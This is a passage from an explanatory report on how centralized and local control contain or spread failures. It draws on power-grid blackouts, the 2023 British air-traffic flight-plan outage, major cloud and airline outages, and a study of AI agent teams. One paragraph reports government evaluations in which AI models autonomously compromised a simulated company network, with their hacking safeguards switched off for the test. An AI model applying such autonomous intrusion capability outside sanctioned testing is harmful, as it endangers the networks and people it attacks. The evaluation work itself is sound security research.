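This cascade spread through rising voltage, not through overloaded lines as in Ohio. Each plant that tripped had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage at other plants and brought their relays closer to tripping. Manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, according to the final report as Albustami and Taha cite it. Only automatic equipment that adjusts to the voltage could have slowed the rise.

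Load shedding operated in both countries but could not stop the collapse. It corrects low frequency, and the same kind of relay had saved the European grid in 2006. This time the problem was high voltage, which disconnecting customers tends to make worse, because it lightens the load on the lines and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power.

T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that the panel could not establish why most of the plants tripped. At least ten disconnections did not meet the requirements, some because relays were set to trip at too low a voltage. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that plant owners had no fault records to hand over. It is therefore uncertain how much correcting the relay settings alone would have slowed the cascade.

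### Which designs contain a cascade

The fast part of a cascade moves too quickly for central decisions. It lasted under three minutes in Ohio and little more than half a minute in Iberia. Central operators can do more beforehand, by keeping enough spare capacity and cutting load while there is still time. In Ohio, they had about an hour between the first tree contact on FirstEnergy's large lines and the rapid collapse. These cases favor hybrid control, with local devices that respond within seconds and central operators who know how those devices will respond.

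Devices don't always need different rules. Governors all follow much the same droop rule, yet they work well together because they respond gradually. The German solar panels were dangerous because their rule switched them from full output to none at a single point. For equipment that can only be on or off, such as a relay, staggered settings are the next best choice.

A gradual rule also has to respond to the right quantity. Spanish wind and solar plants adjusted their reactive power smoothly, but in response to their own output instead of the voltage. The panel recommends that plants control voltage directly wherever possible. It also suggests that operators look into adding central or zonal voltage regulation where the local rules had failed.

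Barriers between networks can contain a cascade, but they can also limit the help a network gets from its neighbors. Québec mostly escaped the 2003 blackout because only direct-current links joined most of its grid to its neighbors, and disturbances pass through these less easily. The Task Force points out that such links also don't provide instant help when a generator fails. A large, closely connected grid can absorb a sudden loss more easily. In July 2026, the 3,800 megawatts that left PJM were less than 4 percent of its demand, and the same loss on a small separate grid could have been disastrous. Brummitt and colleagues' model includes this tradeoff, but it doesn't determine how closely a particular grid should be connected to others.

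Central checks can also find dangerous combinations of local settings before a fault triggers them. On the morning of the Iberian blackout, the operators' calculations showed that the system could survive the loss of any single component, according to Digital Substation (2026). Standard checks like these cover line flows and grid voltages but not the relays inside power plants. Albustami and Taha propose a program that predicts the voltage at each relay after a possible event and warns if one trip would cause another. In simulations, including a 2,000-node grid built to reproduce the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that led to a second trip within the time the relays took to act. The program needs the relays' settings, or at least their likely range, which plant owners would have to supply.

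## When does the center become a single point of failure?

A central program that checks relay settings or reroutes traffic is a single point of failure if its failure alone would stop the whole system. Engineers usually install a second copy that can take over. This protects well against broken machines but much less against mistakes in software or data, because both copies normally run the same program on the same data.

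### What a second copy is worth

Suppose a control center's computer is out of service 0.1 percent of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. If a second copy fails just as often and the failures are independent, both are down together 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, or about 32 seconds a year.

Now suppose that a tenth of each copy's failures have a cause that also stops the other copy, such as a bug in the software they share. The share of time with both copies down is then

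$$P_{both} = \beta p + \big[(1-\beta)\,p\big]^2$$

where $p$ is the share of time each copy is down and $\beta$ is the share of that time due to common causes. The first term is 0.1 × 0.001, or one part in ten thousand. The second term covers coincidences and adds less than a hundredth of that. Both copies are therefore down about 100 times as often as the simple multiplication suggests.

| Copies | Share of failures with a common cause | Time per year with no working copy |
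|---|---|---|
| One | – | 8.8 hours |
| Two | None | 32 seconds |
| Two | 10% | 53 minutes |
| Three | 10% | 53 minutes |
| Two | 1% | 6 minutes |

A third identical copy adds almost no protection, because a common cause that stops two copies stops the third as well. Removing common causes helps far more. The 10 percent figure is invented, and the real share is hard to measure because joint failures are rare.

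### A valid flight plan stops both computers

NATS, the company that controls air traffic over Britain, processed flight plans on a similar pair of computers. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) and NATS's own investigation describe how both stopped on August 28, 2023.

Airlines file a plan for each flight that lists its route as a series of named points, called waypoints. EUROCONTROL converts the plans to a common format, adds waypoints, and sends them to the countries that need them. In Britain, a program then extracts the part of the route that lies in British airspace for the controllers' screens. The program ran on two systems in separate rooms, each with its own power supply and data feed, but both used the same software and the same kind of hardware.

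August 28 was a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year. At 8:32 a.m., the program received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

1. The program found the waypoint where the flight would enter British airspace and began to look for the one where it would leave.
2. It rejected the first two candidates, correctly, because EUROCONTROL had added them and they were not in the airline's original plan.
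3. The third candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The program accepted the match.
4. The flight now seemed to leave British airspace long before it entered. The program treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself, so that nothing false would reach the controllers.

The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. Both copies had stopped within about 20 seconds.

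The airline's flight plan met the international rules. More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another waypoint. NATS lists six conditions that all had to hold for the program to fail, and the program had processed over 15 million plans since 2018 without meeting that combination.

Staff could still type in plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, while the program handled 800 an hour at busy times. The controllers' main system held four hours of plans, which became less accurate as flights changed their routes and times. To keep traffic at a level controllers could handle safely, NATS limited it to 360 flights an hour from 11:00 and lowered the limit in steps to 30 by 13:00. Neither investigation found any safety incident caused by the failure.

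### Four hours to reach the manufacturer

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:32 | Both copies stop |
| 8:59 | On-site engineers try restarting the software |
| 9:06 | They call a specialist, who is on duty at home |
| 10:12 | They agree that the specialist has to come in |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives after a drive through heavy traffic |
| 11:53 | Staff contact the company's design expert |
| 12:39 | The design expert calls the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft |
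| 12:58 | The manufacturer has the operator isolate the faulty message |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last traffic limits end |

Restarting the program failed each time because a separate message switch holds each plan until the program confirms that it has processed it. The program never confirmed the plan for the Paris flight, so the switch sent it again at every reconnection and the program shut down again. The engineers had set up a queue to hold back new plans but did not know that this plan was waiting in a different one. Both systems were working as designed, and nobody at NATS understood the connection between them well enough to see the problem.

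The staff followed the escalation rules, under which each level of engineer tried its own remedies before calling the next. The panel criticized the fact that no one person was in charge of the whole incident. The manufacturer estimated that it found the solution within half an hour of the first call.

The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights canceled, 95,000 waited more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. Some got home only the following weekend. The panel put the total cost at 75 to 100 million pounds.

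NATS calculated that keeping such specialists on site at all times would cost 11.5 to 16.9 million pounds a year. The panel instead recommended matching on-site cover to demand, with more in the busy summer months. This would have saved some time on August 28, but the specialist's restarts failed too. Calling the manufacturer earlier would have saved more time at almost no cost.

Many of the panel's 34 recommendations concern the treatment of passengers. The panel also recommends that NATS warn airlines and airports sooner, since several of them first heard of the failure from the news, and that the industry rehearse major failures together. The report on a British outage in December 2014 had already described a lack of joint planning.

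### One file on every machine

Cloudflare runs machines in hundreds of cities that stand between websites and their visitors, filtering out attacks and delivering pages faster. No single machine carries all the traffic, yet on November 18, 2025, most of the network's core traffic failed for about three hours (Cloudflare, 2025).

One of the company's services estimates how likely a visitor is to be a bot, or automated program. Its model weighs a list of traits, and every few minutes a database query produces a new file of these traits for all the machines. That morning, engineers changed the database's permissions, which made the query return many traits more than once and doubled the file's size. The machines' software had reserved memory for 200 traits, far more than the 60 or so it normally used. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed.

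At first, only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the whole network failed, recovered and failed again. This looked like an attack to the engineers, and the company's status page, which ran on other companies' machines, happened to go down at the same time. At 14:24 the engineers stopped the system from creating new files. They then sent out an old, good file through the same channel and restarted the software, and by 14:30 most traffic was flowing.

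ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors internet services, recorded errors from servers rather than failed connections. The machines and the links between them were working, but the shared file had failed.

### Centers that don't appear on the map

Each Cloudflare machine decides whether to let a visitor through, so control is local in that respect. But every machine gets the information for this decision from one query. That makes the query a center, though a map of the machines would not show it. The British computers had separate rooms and power supplies but ran the same program on the same stream of flight plans. Neither the Optus routers nor the German solar panels had a common controller, but each group shared a setting.

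Engineers can look for such hidden centers by working out, for each program, settings file and data feed, how many parts would stop if it were wrong. The search has to include the tools used for repairs. Cloudflare says its engineers were slower to end the outage because the company protects its internal systems with its own products. Customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings, because the login page for their control panel uses a Cloudflare test that tells people from bots, and the test was down. The company has since built backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practiced using it in April 2026.

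### The center as a target

Unlike accidental failures, attacks can be aimed at a chosen part of the system. As an invented example, suppose a city has 500 traffic signals, each with its own roadside cabinet, and that breaking into a cabinet takes an hour while breaking into the well-guarded central computer takes 100 hours. An attacker would need 500 hours to take over every signal through the cabinets, but only 100 through the central computer. If all the cabinets have the same password, though, the first hour of work gives access to most of them, and the local design is the easier target.

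Backups also help less against attackers than against accidents. An attacker who finds a flaw in one copy can use it on every other copy that runs the same software. In the formula for two copies, $\beta$ is then 1, so the backup adds no protection.

Breaking into networks is getting cheaper. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The network had been through a security review and, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), had no intentionally planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated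 50 dollars in computing.

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test simulated a company's network, not a control room, so it is indirect evidence about grids or air traffic. It does bear on the 500 signals. Having many separate devices is safer partly because each one takes work to break into, and that protection shrinks if a program can do the work for a few dollars. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that organizations must reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

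Local devices that the center cannot override limit what an intruder who controls the center can do. Someone who took over a city's signal computer could jam the streets, but the conflict monitor in each signal cabinet would still cut off simultaneous green lights for crossing traffic, unless the intruder could also change the monitor.

An outage can also make attacks easier. After the Cloudflare failure, Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for organizations that had worked around it, such as who had approved emergency routing changes and whether staff had moved work to personal devices. It urged them to plan a fallback for the next outage instead of relying on "decentralized improvisation".

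### Releasing changes in stages

Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to a growing share of customers, and automatically withdrew a release if errors rose. But configuration files, such as the list of traits, went to the whole network within seconds. Both of its global outages in late 2025 came from configuration. The second, on December 5, took down 28 percent of the applications on its network for about 25 minutes.

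Staging an update can greatly reduce the damage from a bad file. Suppose the file stops every machine it reaches and a repair takes three hours. Sending it everywhere at once loses 180 minutes of the whole network's service. If it goes to 1 percent of the machines first and monitoring catches it after ten minutes, before it reaches the rest, the loss is 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 minutes.

Staging also delays good changes, so a company that stages every security fix leaves most of its customers exposed for a little longer. Cloudflare updates its list of traits often because attackers change their methods, and the December change was meant to protect customers from a newly found weakness in widely used software.

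By spring 2026, Cloudflare had extended staged release to the configuration of all products that handle customer traffic. The company projects that a file like the one in November would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. Microsoft's experience with its sliced controllers is consistent with that projection.

Staged release catches only faults that show up soon. The manufacturer rewrote much of the British flight-plan program in 2021, but this fault did not appear until August 2023. Trying the new version on a tenth of the flights first would not have exposed a fault triggered only by one particular route.

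### Two different programs

If the copies run different software, a bug in one may not affect the other. Cloudflare tested this by accident because it was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one. When both versions received the same oversized file, the new one returned errors. The old one kept delivering pages but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked likely bots turned away many real people. During the outage, engineers reduced the damage by moving some services back to the old version.

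In June 2024, after the panel had finished its report, NATS engineers made a more careful comparison by running the Paris flight plan through the original 2018 version of the program. That version would have sent the plan to staff for manual processing and continued processing the others. It had a check for nonsensical results that was missing from the 2021 version, and NATS had not known about the check.

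Both versions also lacked the code to ignore duplicate waypoints that come before British airspace. NATS had asked for it in its design document, but the manufacturer left it out. Different programs can therefore share a mistake, especially if the same company writes them. The 2018 version could not simply have served as the backup either, since the rewrite was for a new way of routing flights over Scotland.

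NATS has a second, different program for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio. It says developing and checking one for its other systems would cost too much, and neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any air traffic provider that has one for flight plans. The panel asked NATS to review this policy and explain which systems have a second program.

### Setting one bad input aside

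The panel concluded that the program should have quarantined the flight plan it could not process. NATS objected that the software could not detect whether one plan was faulty or many. Dropping a plan is also dangerous, because a controller may then have to handle an aircraft without any data about it. Later messages can amend earlier ones, so losing one may corrupt those that follow. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the backup should not have received a plan that had just stopped the primary.

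Counting faulty plans could address part of NATS's objection. Staff can enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, or 7.5 percent of the 800 in a busy hour. The program could pass faulty plans to staff, along with any later messages about the same flights, and shut down only if the number approached what staff could manage. The 2018 version's response to the Paris flight shows that passing a single plan to staff was technically possible.

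Cloudflare has made a similar change. A machine that receives a file it cannot read now keeps the last good one, as routers that fail static do. If it has no good file, it lets traffic through without a bot score, which engineers call failing open. Failing open suits a website, where the worst result is usually some unwanted visitors, but it gives attackers a reason to crash the filter and would be a poor rule for keeping aircraft apart.

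### Easier to test, watch and repair

Despite these failures, a center has advantages in reliability. Engineers can test one program more thoroughly than thousands of devices from different makers, and they can watch it around the clock. Before August 2023, the British program had gone almost five years without causing delays. The outage that month lasted just under six hours, about 0.014 percent of that period.

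A center is also quicker to repair once someone knows what to do. Cloudflare restored most of its traffic within minutes of sending out one good file through the same channel that had spread the bad one. NATS immediately blocked similar flight plans with a filter and installed a permanent fix within 21 days. Germany, by contrast, had to retrofit more than 300,000 solar power systems to change a single frequency setting.

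How quickly a system is repaired depends on people who understand it, and they can be hard to find or replace. NATS said in its investigation that its systems are so complex and change so often that it is effectively impossible to keep an up-to-date map of how they connect. NATS called this a minor finding, but the panel called it a major one. The replacement for the flight-plan program, once due in 2015, is now planned for 2030, and the panel expects the staff who know the current system to have retired by then.

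## How do these systems come back after a collapse?

Fixing the fault that started an outage does not always end it. The parts of a system may keep overloading one another, or each may need another running before it can start. Operators then have to cut demand or restart the parts in a workable order, sometimes without their usual tools.

### Why an outage can outlast its cause

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an online service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. Interference from another program briefly cuts its capacity to 600. Some requests go unanswered, and the programs that sent them try again. Soon they are sending every request twice, so 1,400 arrive each second. When the interference stops, capacity returns to 1,000, but the service is still overloaded.

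The queue of requests keeps the overload going. By the time the service reaches a request, the sender has given up and sent it again, so most of the work goes into answers that nobody is waiting for. Operators can break this loop by turning away enough requests. If senders try everything twice, accepting 600 new requests a second still brings 1,200 and the queue keeps growing, while accepting 450 brings 900 and the queue shrinks. Once answers arrive on time, the repeats stop and operators can accept all 700 new requests a second again.

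A service is safe from this trap if its normal load is below

$$C_{stable} = \frac{C_{norm}}{w}$$

where $C_{norm}$ is its normal capacity and $w$ is the largest factor by which an overload can multiply its work. In the example $w$ is 2, so the limit is 500 requests a second. If senders may retry twice, $w$ is 3 and the limit falls to 333. If they may retry forever, no load is safe.

Staying below the limit means leaving much of the equipment idle, so operators usually accept the risk. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache, a fast store of recent answers, handling 90 percent of requests, the system can serve 3,000. If the cache fails at that load, the database gets ten times the requests it can handle. Its answers come too late to refill the cache, so the overload continues.

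Bronson and colleagues named this kind of collapse a metastable failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). The trigger can be small and brief, and the collapse continues after it is removed. Huang and colleagues then searched hundreds of public incident reports for examples and, with one case from inside Twitter, described 22 at 11 organizations. They attribute at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud business over a decade to metastable failure. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 failures, and the most common remedy was to cut load. The researchers had to use their judgment where reports gave few details, and companies mostly publish reports on severe outages, so the study cannot show how often ordinary faults turn into metastable ones.

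In Twitter's case, capacity shrank rather than the load multiplying. During a test at peak load, longer queues filled the computers' memory, so the software spent more time clearing it, which slowed jobs and lengthened the queues further. Engineers cut the load three times, but the service stayed below its target for many minutes, until they restarted it.

The engineer Marc Brooker welcomed the work on metastable failure but thought its novelty was overstated, since control engineers and operations researchers already knew such problems well (Brooker, 2021). City gridlock is a familiar example, because queues that block intersections can remain after the rush that caused them has ended.

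### Restarting a dead grid

A power grid is hard to restart after a total blackout because most large power plants need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can produce any, and they normally take it from the grid. Operators have to begin with the few plants that can start without outside power, a process called a black start. Hydroelectric plants are well suited to this because they need little more than enough stored energy to open the water gates.

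1. Operators open the switches between sections of the dead network, so that the first plant does not have to supply everything at once.
2. A black-start plant starts up and energizes a line to nearby substations, creating a small separate grid called an island.
3. Operators connect customers in small blocks and raise the plant's output to match each one.
4. The island supplies other plants with the power they need to start, and it grows.
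5. Operators match the island's voltage, frequency and timing to those of a neighboring island or a live grid, then close the switch between them.

The third step is delicate because a small island has few running plants to absorb a mistake. Suppose a black-start plant can produce 200 megawatts and its governor has the usual 5 percent droop, meaning that on Europe's 50-hertz grid, frequency falls by 2.5 hertz as the plant goes from no load to full output. Connecting 20 megawatts of customers uses a tenth of the plant's capacity, so frequency settles 0.25 hertz lower until operators raise the governor's setpoint. Connecting 100 megawatts would lower it by 1.25 hertz, to 48.75, and relays would start cutting customers off again. On a grid with 10,000 megawatts of running plants, the same 100 megawatts would lower frequency by only 0.025 hertz, which is why connecting to a large live grid helps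 so much.

Rooftop solar panels make the balancing harder. If operators connect a neighborhood that uses 20 megawatts and its panels then restart automatically and produce 15, the island's plant has to cut its output by 15 megawatts soon after raising it by 20.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power after rising voltage disconnected one power plant after another. They restored it using both possible sources of power: black starts, in which plants start without power from the grid, and neighboring grids that were still running. ENTSO-E (2025) published the main steps of the recovery, and Digital Substation reports how much load was lost.

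| | Spain | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Load lost | 25,638 MW | 5,900 MW |
| First line to a neighbor back in service | 12:44, with France | 18:36, with Spain |
| Black starts | Several hydro plants begin by about 13:30 | Succeed at 16:11 and 17:26 |
| Transmission grid restored | About 4:00 the next day | 0:22 the next day |

Spain had a live line from France 11 minutes after the collapse and one from Morocco 20 minutes later. Operators spread power inward from the borders while using hydroelectric plants to start islands, which are separately powered sections of the grid, inside the country. Eight islands were running by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest. Attempts to start islands failed in Galicia, Cantabria, Andalusia and several other areas, so operators re-energized those areas from neighboring zones (Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*). All of Spain's substations had power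 by 4:00 the next morning, and the operator had restored 99.95 percent of demand by 7:00 (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

Portugal's grid connects by land only to Spain's, so it had to restart on its own. Its operator asked two plants for a black start at 12:35 and 12:43 (PAC World), but their first attempts failed. The first island formed more than three and a half hours after the first request. At 18:36 a line from Spain reconnected Portugal to the continental grid, and restoration sped up.

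Portugal restored power in about 12 hours and Spain in about 16, but Spain had more than four times as much load to reconnect, so the times do not show which approach was better. The failed islands are more informative because they show that a neighboring grid with power could take the place of a failed black start. Where no such neighbor was available, restoration had to wait for the black start.

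Power Magazine also lists what slowed restoration, based on the expert panel's final report. Black-start units were hard to start, solar power that operators could not control destabilized the islands, and operators could not see what small generators were doing. The grid operators' voice links worked, but those of some local distribution companies and power plants failed. The panel recommends realistic black-start tests at least every three years, joint exercises, and voice links that work for 24 hours without the public telephone network. The exercises would cover who acts as "frequency master", the plant or operator responsible for an island's frequency. In normal operation, thousands of governors share that job without anyone assigning it.

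### Facebook: the repair tools were on the failed network

On October 4, 2021, Facebook and the company's other services disappeared from the internet for about six hours (Richard, 2022, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*). During routine maintenance, an engineer ran a command meant to check spare capacity, and it disconnected the company's entire backbone, the private network that joins its data centers. A program that should have blocked such commands had a bug and let it through.

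A local rule then made the outage worse. Each of the company's name servers, which tell browsers where to find its websites, stops announcing itself to the internet when it loses contact with the data centers. If one location is faulty, this sends users to a healthy one. But all the servers had lost contact at the same moment, so they all withdrew, even though they were still working.

Facebook (2021) reports that engineers could not reach the data centers remotely because both the normal network and the separate emergency one were down. Many of their diagnostic tools also needed the missing name servers. The company sent people to the buildings, where strict security and routers designed to be hard to modify slowed the repair. Facebook considered the slower recovery an acceptable tradeoff for the daily protection these measures provide.

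When the backbone came back, engineers increased the load gradually. Power use in individual data centers had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded electrical equipment and caches. They had practiced gradual restarts many times in "storm" drills, in which the company deliberately shuts down a service, a data center or a whole region. They had never rehearsed losing the backbone, but the drills had taught them how to restart. The company, now called Meta, has since added drills in which a data center loses power without warning, and describes them in *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026).

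### Amazon: a backlog that outlasted the repair

Amazon's outage of October 19 and 20, 2025, began with a race between programs that were meant to back one another up. The outage affected the northern Virginia region, where many other Amazon services depend on a database called DynamoDB. A program called the Planner regularly updates the list of machines that should receive the database's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run independently in separate locations and put the latest list into the internet's address system.

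The *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, explains what went wrong. One Enactor checked that its list was new, then ran into long delays. Meanwhile, a second Enactor installed a much newer list and started deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the newer list with its old one, which the second Enactor deleted because it was so old. This left the database with no address, and the leftover records prevented any Enactor from installing another list.

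Engineers found the cause within an hour and restored the address by 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the outage began. But the outage continued for almost twelve more hours, until 2:20 p.m.

The largest delay came from the program that manages the physical servers on which customers' virtual machines run. It must regularly renew a lease on each server, and it cannot start a new virtual machine on a server without one. Renewal needs the database, so leases expired during the fault. When the database returned, the program tried to renew so many leases that attempts timed out and rejoined the queue.

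Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program can process 100 renewals a minute, each attempt expires after 10 minutes, and 5,000 servers need a lease. If it works on all of them at once, each renewal would take 50 minutes, so every attempt expires and no server gets a lease. If it admits 500 at a time, each batch finishes in 5 minutes, and all the servers have leases after 50 minutes.

Amazon had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this situation, which it calls congestive collapse. After trying other remedies, its engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the managers, which cleared their queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) also uses "congestive collapse" for metastable failure and proposes models that would let engineers predict it.

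The next program, which sends new virtual machines their network settings, had its own backlog and did not clear it until 10:36. New machines without settings failed their health checks, although they were otherwise sound. Automatic rules took them out of service and put them back, which overloaded the health-checking system until it removed healthy capacity too. Engineers switched off part of this automation at 9:36. Virtual machines that were already running before the outage stayed healthy throughout, as routers do when they fail static.

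### Southwest: software that could not catch up

In late December 2022, Southwest Airlines canceled 16,900 flights over 11 days and stranded more than two million passengers, according to ch-aviation's *Southwest hit with $140mn fine after storm cancellations*. A winter storm started the cancellations, but it had passed long before the airline recovered.

Southwest used one program to rearrange aircraft and passengers and another, SkySolver, to rearrange crews. In *Written Testimony of Captain Casey Murray* (2023), the pilots' union president told the Senate that the first program took little account of crews, so its plans could assign planes that nobody was available to fly. The airline's operations chief acknowledged that SkySolver was good at planning ahead but could not record changes that had already happened (Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?*).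 When flights were canceled faster than staff could enter the changes, SkySolver worked from outdated crew positions.

Staff fell back on paper and telephones. Crews had to call in to report where they were, some waited on hold for hours, and the delays caused more cancellations and more calls. This loop resembles a retry storm, with schedulers as the overloaded service. On December 26 the airline cut its schedule by more than half for several days to reset its operations. It also flew 517 planes without passengers to put aircraft and crews back in position.

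Murray argues that even the reset was crude, because it canceled many flights that did have crews and disrupted those crews' later assignments. The union was in a dispute with the airline, and the airline's chief executive, Bob Jordan, rejected the idea that technology caused the collapse. He said the storm disrupted the network until the software was "having to solve problems that were already in the past". Murray and Jordan disagree about blame, but both describe a program that could not catch up. Other airlines used SkySolver through the same storm without such trouble, so the software alone does not explain the collapse.

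Southwest responded by spending 112.4 million dollars on its central operations control, including programs that help aircraft and crews recover together. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025), its rank among the ten largest American airlines rose from sixth to third for punctuality and from eighth to third for completing its scheduled flights. The department credits the investment and forgave the last 11 million dollars of a fine because of it. But the airline spent over a billion dollars on its operations in all, so other spending may have contributed, and nine months of rankings are weak evidence of how it would handle another storm like that one.

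### What got them running again

Manual work succeeded when people had a few decisions to make, but not when they had thousands. Amazon's engineers could repair one address by hand. Southwest's schedulers could not track a whole airline's crews on paper, and staff entering British flight plans by hand in 2023 could process only a small part of the normal number. A manual fallback therefore helps most if operators cut the load to what people can handle.

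Practice helped even when the exercise did not match the event. Facebook's engineers had rehearsed smaller restarts and brought the services back without another general failure. Amazon's engineers had no procedure for the lease backlog and decided to limit incoming work almost two hours after the database came back. Portugal had designated plants for a black start, but they still failed at the first attempt. Equipment needed only after a collapse can stay broken for years unnoticed unless someone tests it.

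Nearly every recovery involved cutting load, which does not always require a central controller. Senders can limit their own retries, and a service can refuse work when its queue gets too long. Amazon plans to add a queue-based limit to the system that distributes network settings, so a local rule will replace a step its engineers took by hand.

### Does recovery need a center more than normal running does?

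Power grids and airlines probably need central coordination to recover from a collapse. Generator governors need a common frequency to share a load, and a dead grid doesn't have one. Someone has to decide which lines to energize first, who controls each island (a section running separately from the rest of the grid) and when two islands can join. An airline has to bring together a plane, a crew that can legally fly and a gate, and after mass cancellations nobody at one airport knows where all the missing planes and crews are.

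Local rules can also work against a recovery, because engineers usually write them for isolated faults. Facebook's name servers withdrew their routes, Amazon's health checks removed healthy machines, and solar panels reconnected when the islands could not absorb their power. Each rule made sense when the rest of the system was working. During a general failure, people who can see the whole system need the authority to switch such rules off.

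Internet routing is the main counterexample. When a broken link returns, the networks on either side announce their routes again and traffic comes back within minutes, without anyone directing it. This works because routers can start in almost any order without endangering each other. Where the order does matter, the center may have failed too, as at Facebook and Amazon. The people directing a recovery therefore need working communications, a way into the equipment and an accurate list of what is running, all independent of the system they are trying to restart.

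These cases may overstate the need for a center, since recoveries that local rules complete in seconds rarely lead to an investigation.

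## Which works better for teams of AI agents, a leader or peers?

Researchers can give identical tasks to a team of AI agents with a leader and to a team of peers, a test that operators cannot run on power grids or airlines. In the broadest such comparison, neither type of team did better overall, and teams on average did no better than one agent working alone. The results depended mostly on whether a task split naturally into separate parts.

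### Five layouts

The agents in these tests are language models (programs trained on large amounts of text) that can use tools such as a web browser. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways to arrange them.

- One agent does the whole task.
- Three independent agents each work on the task, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
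- An orchestrator divides the task among three workers, checks what they return, and can send them back to work for up to five rounds.
- Three peers work in parallel, debate their findings for three rounds and settle on an answer together.
- In a mix, an orchestrator directs the workers, who can also send messages to one another.

The mix of leader and peers differs from hybrid control on a power grid, where governors make their own decisions within the center's setpoints. Workers in the mix mainly get extra messages.

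### Same budget, different tasks

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in all five layouts on four sets of tasks, for a total of 180 configurations. Kim and Liu (2026) summarized that version in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*. A revision added two sets of computing tasks with eight of the models, bringing the total to 260 configurations. Every layout had the same total reasoning budget, so a team could not do better simply by reasoning more.

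The table gives the share of tasks that a single agent solved and the relative change with each kind of team.

| Tasks | One agent | Orchestrator | Peers | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Step-by-step planning | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |
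| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |

The financial questions suit a team because several agents can research them at once. One worker read regulatory news, another read company filings and a third looked at operations. The orchestrator combined their findings, and the success rate rose from 34.9 to 63.1 percent.

The planning tasks come from the game Minecraft, where an agent has to craft objects in the right order. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps: looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting. An orchestrator split the work among three workers, one each for the recipe, the inventory and the crafting. Looking up the recipe takes a moment and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third worker had much to do, and the messages used up the budget. The mix lost the least, but it still did 39 percent worse than one agent.

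On the sixth set, which consists of command-line tasks, an orchestrator made results 19.2 percent worse and independent agents made them 1.7 percent better. Over all six sets, the average change was −0.3 percent. The average alone isn't very informative, since adding another set like the financial one would make it clearly positive.

Communication between agents leaves fewer tokens for each turn. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, peers 26.1, a team with an orchestrator 27.7 and the mix 44.3. The reasoning budget averaged 4,800 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a single agent had about 670 per turn and an agent in the mix had about 110. Kim and colleagues' formula predicts 157 turns for a team of ten, which would leave about 30 tokens per turn on the same budget. Token use was not perfectly matched across layouts, however. A single agent got about three times as many successes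 per token as a team with an orchestrator, although their success rates were nearly equal, so the teams must have used more tokens in total.

Kim and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that a team adds little once a single agent can solve about 45 percent of the tasks. The table fits this rule fairly well, but the statistical support is weaker than it looks. The p-value was 0.004, meaning that a pattern this strong would rarely arise by luck, but it rose to 0.105 once the researchers allowed for having only six sets of tasks. The less surprising finding that teams do better on tasks where one agent also does better held up.

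Their predictive model picked the best layout for 87 percent of the configurations held back for testing. It did less well on the web-browsing tasks with three newer models. It predicted that the mix would do best with each of them, solving 56 percent of the tasks, but the mix solved only 39 to 44 percent. An orchestrator or peers did best each time, beating a single agent by 3 percentage points with GPT-5.2 and by 14 with the two Gemini models. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these gains and losses have probably changed in size.

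### Seventeen times the errors?

Kim and colleagues report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for a team with an orchestrator. These figures cannot be multiples of a single agent's failure rate, because a single agent failed on 53 percent of the tasks, and 17.2 times that would be more than 900 percent.

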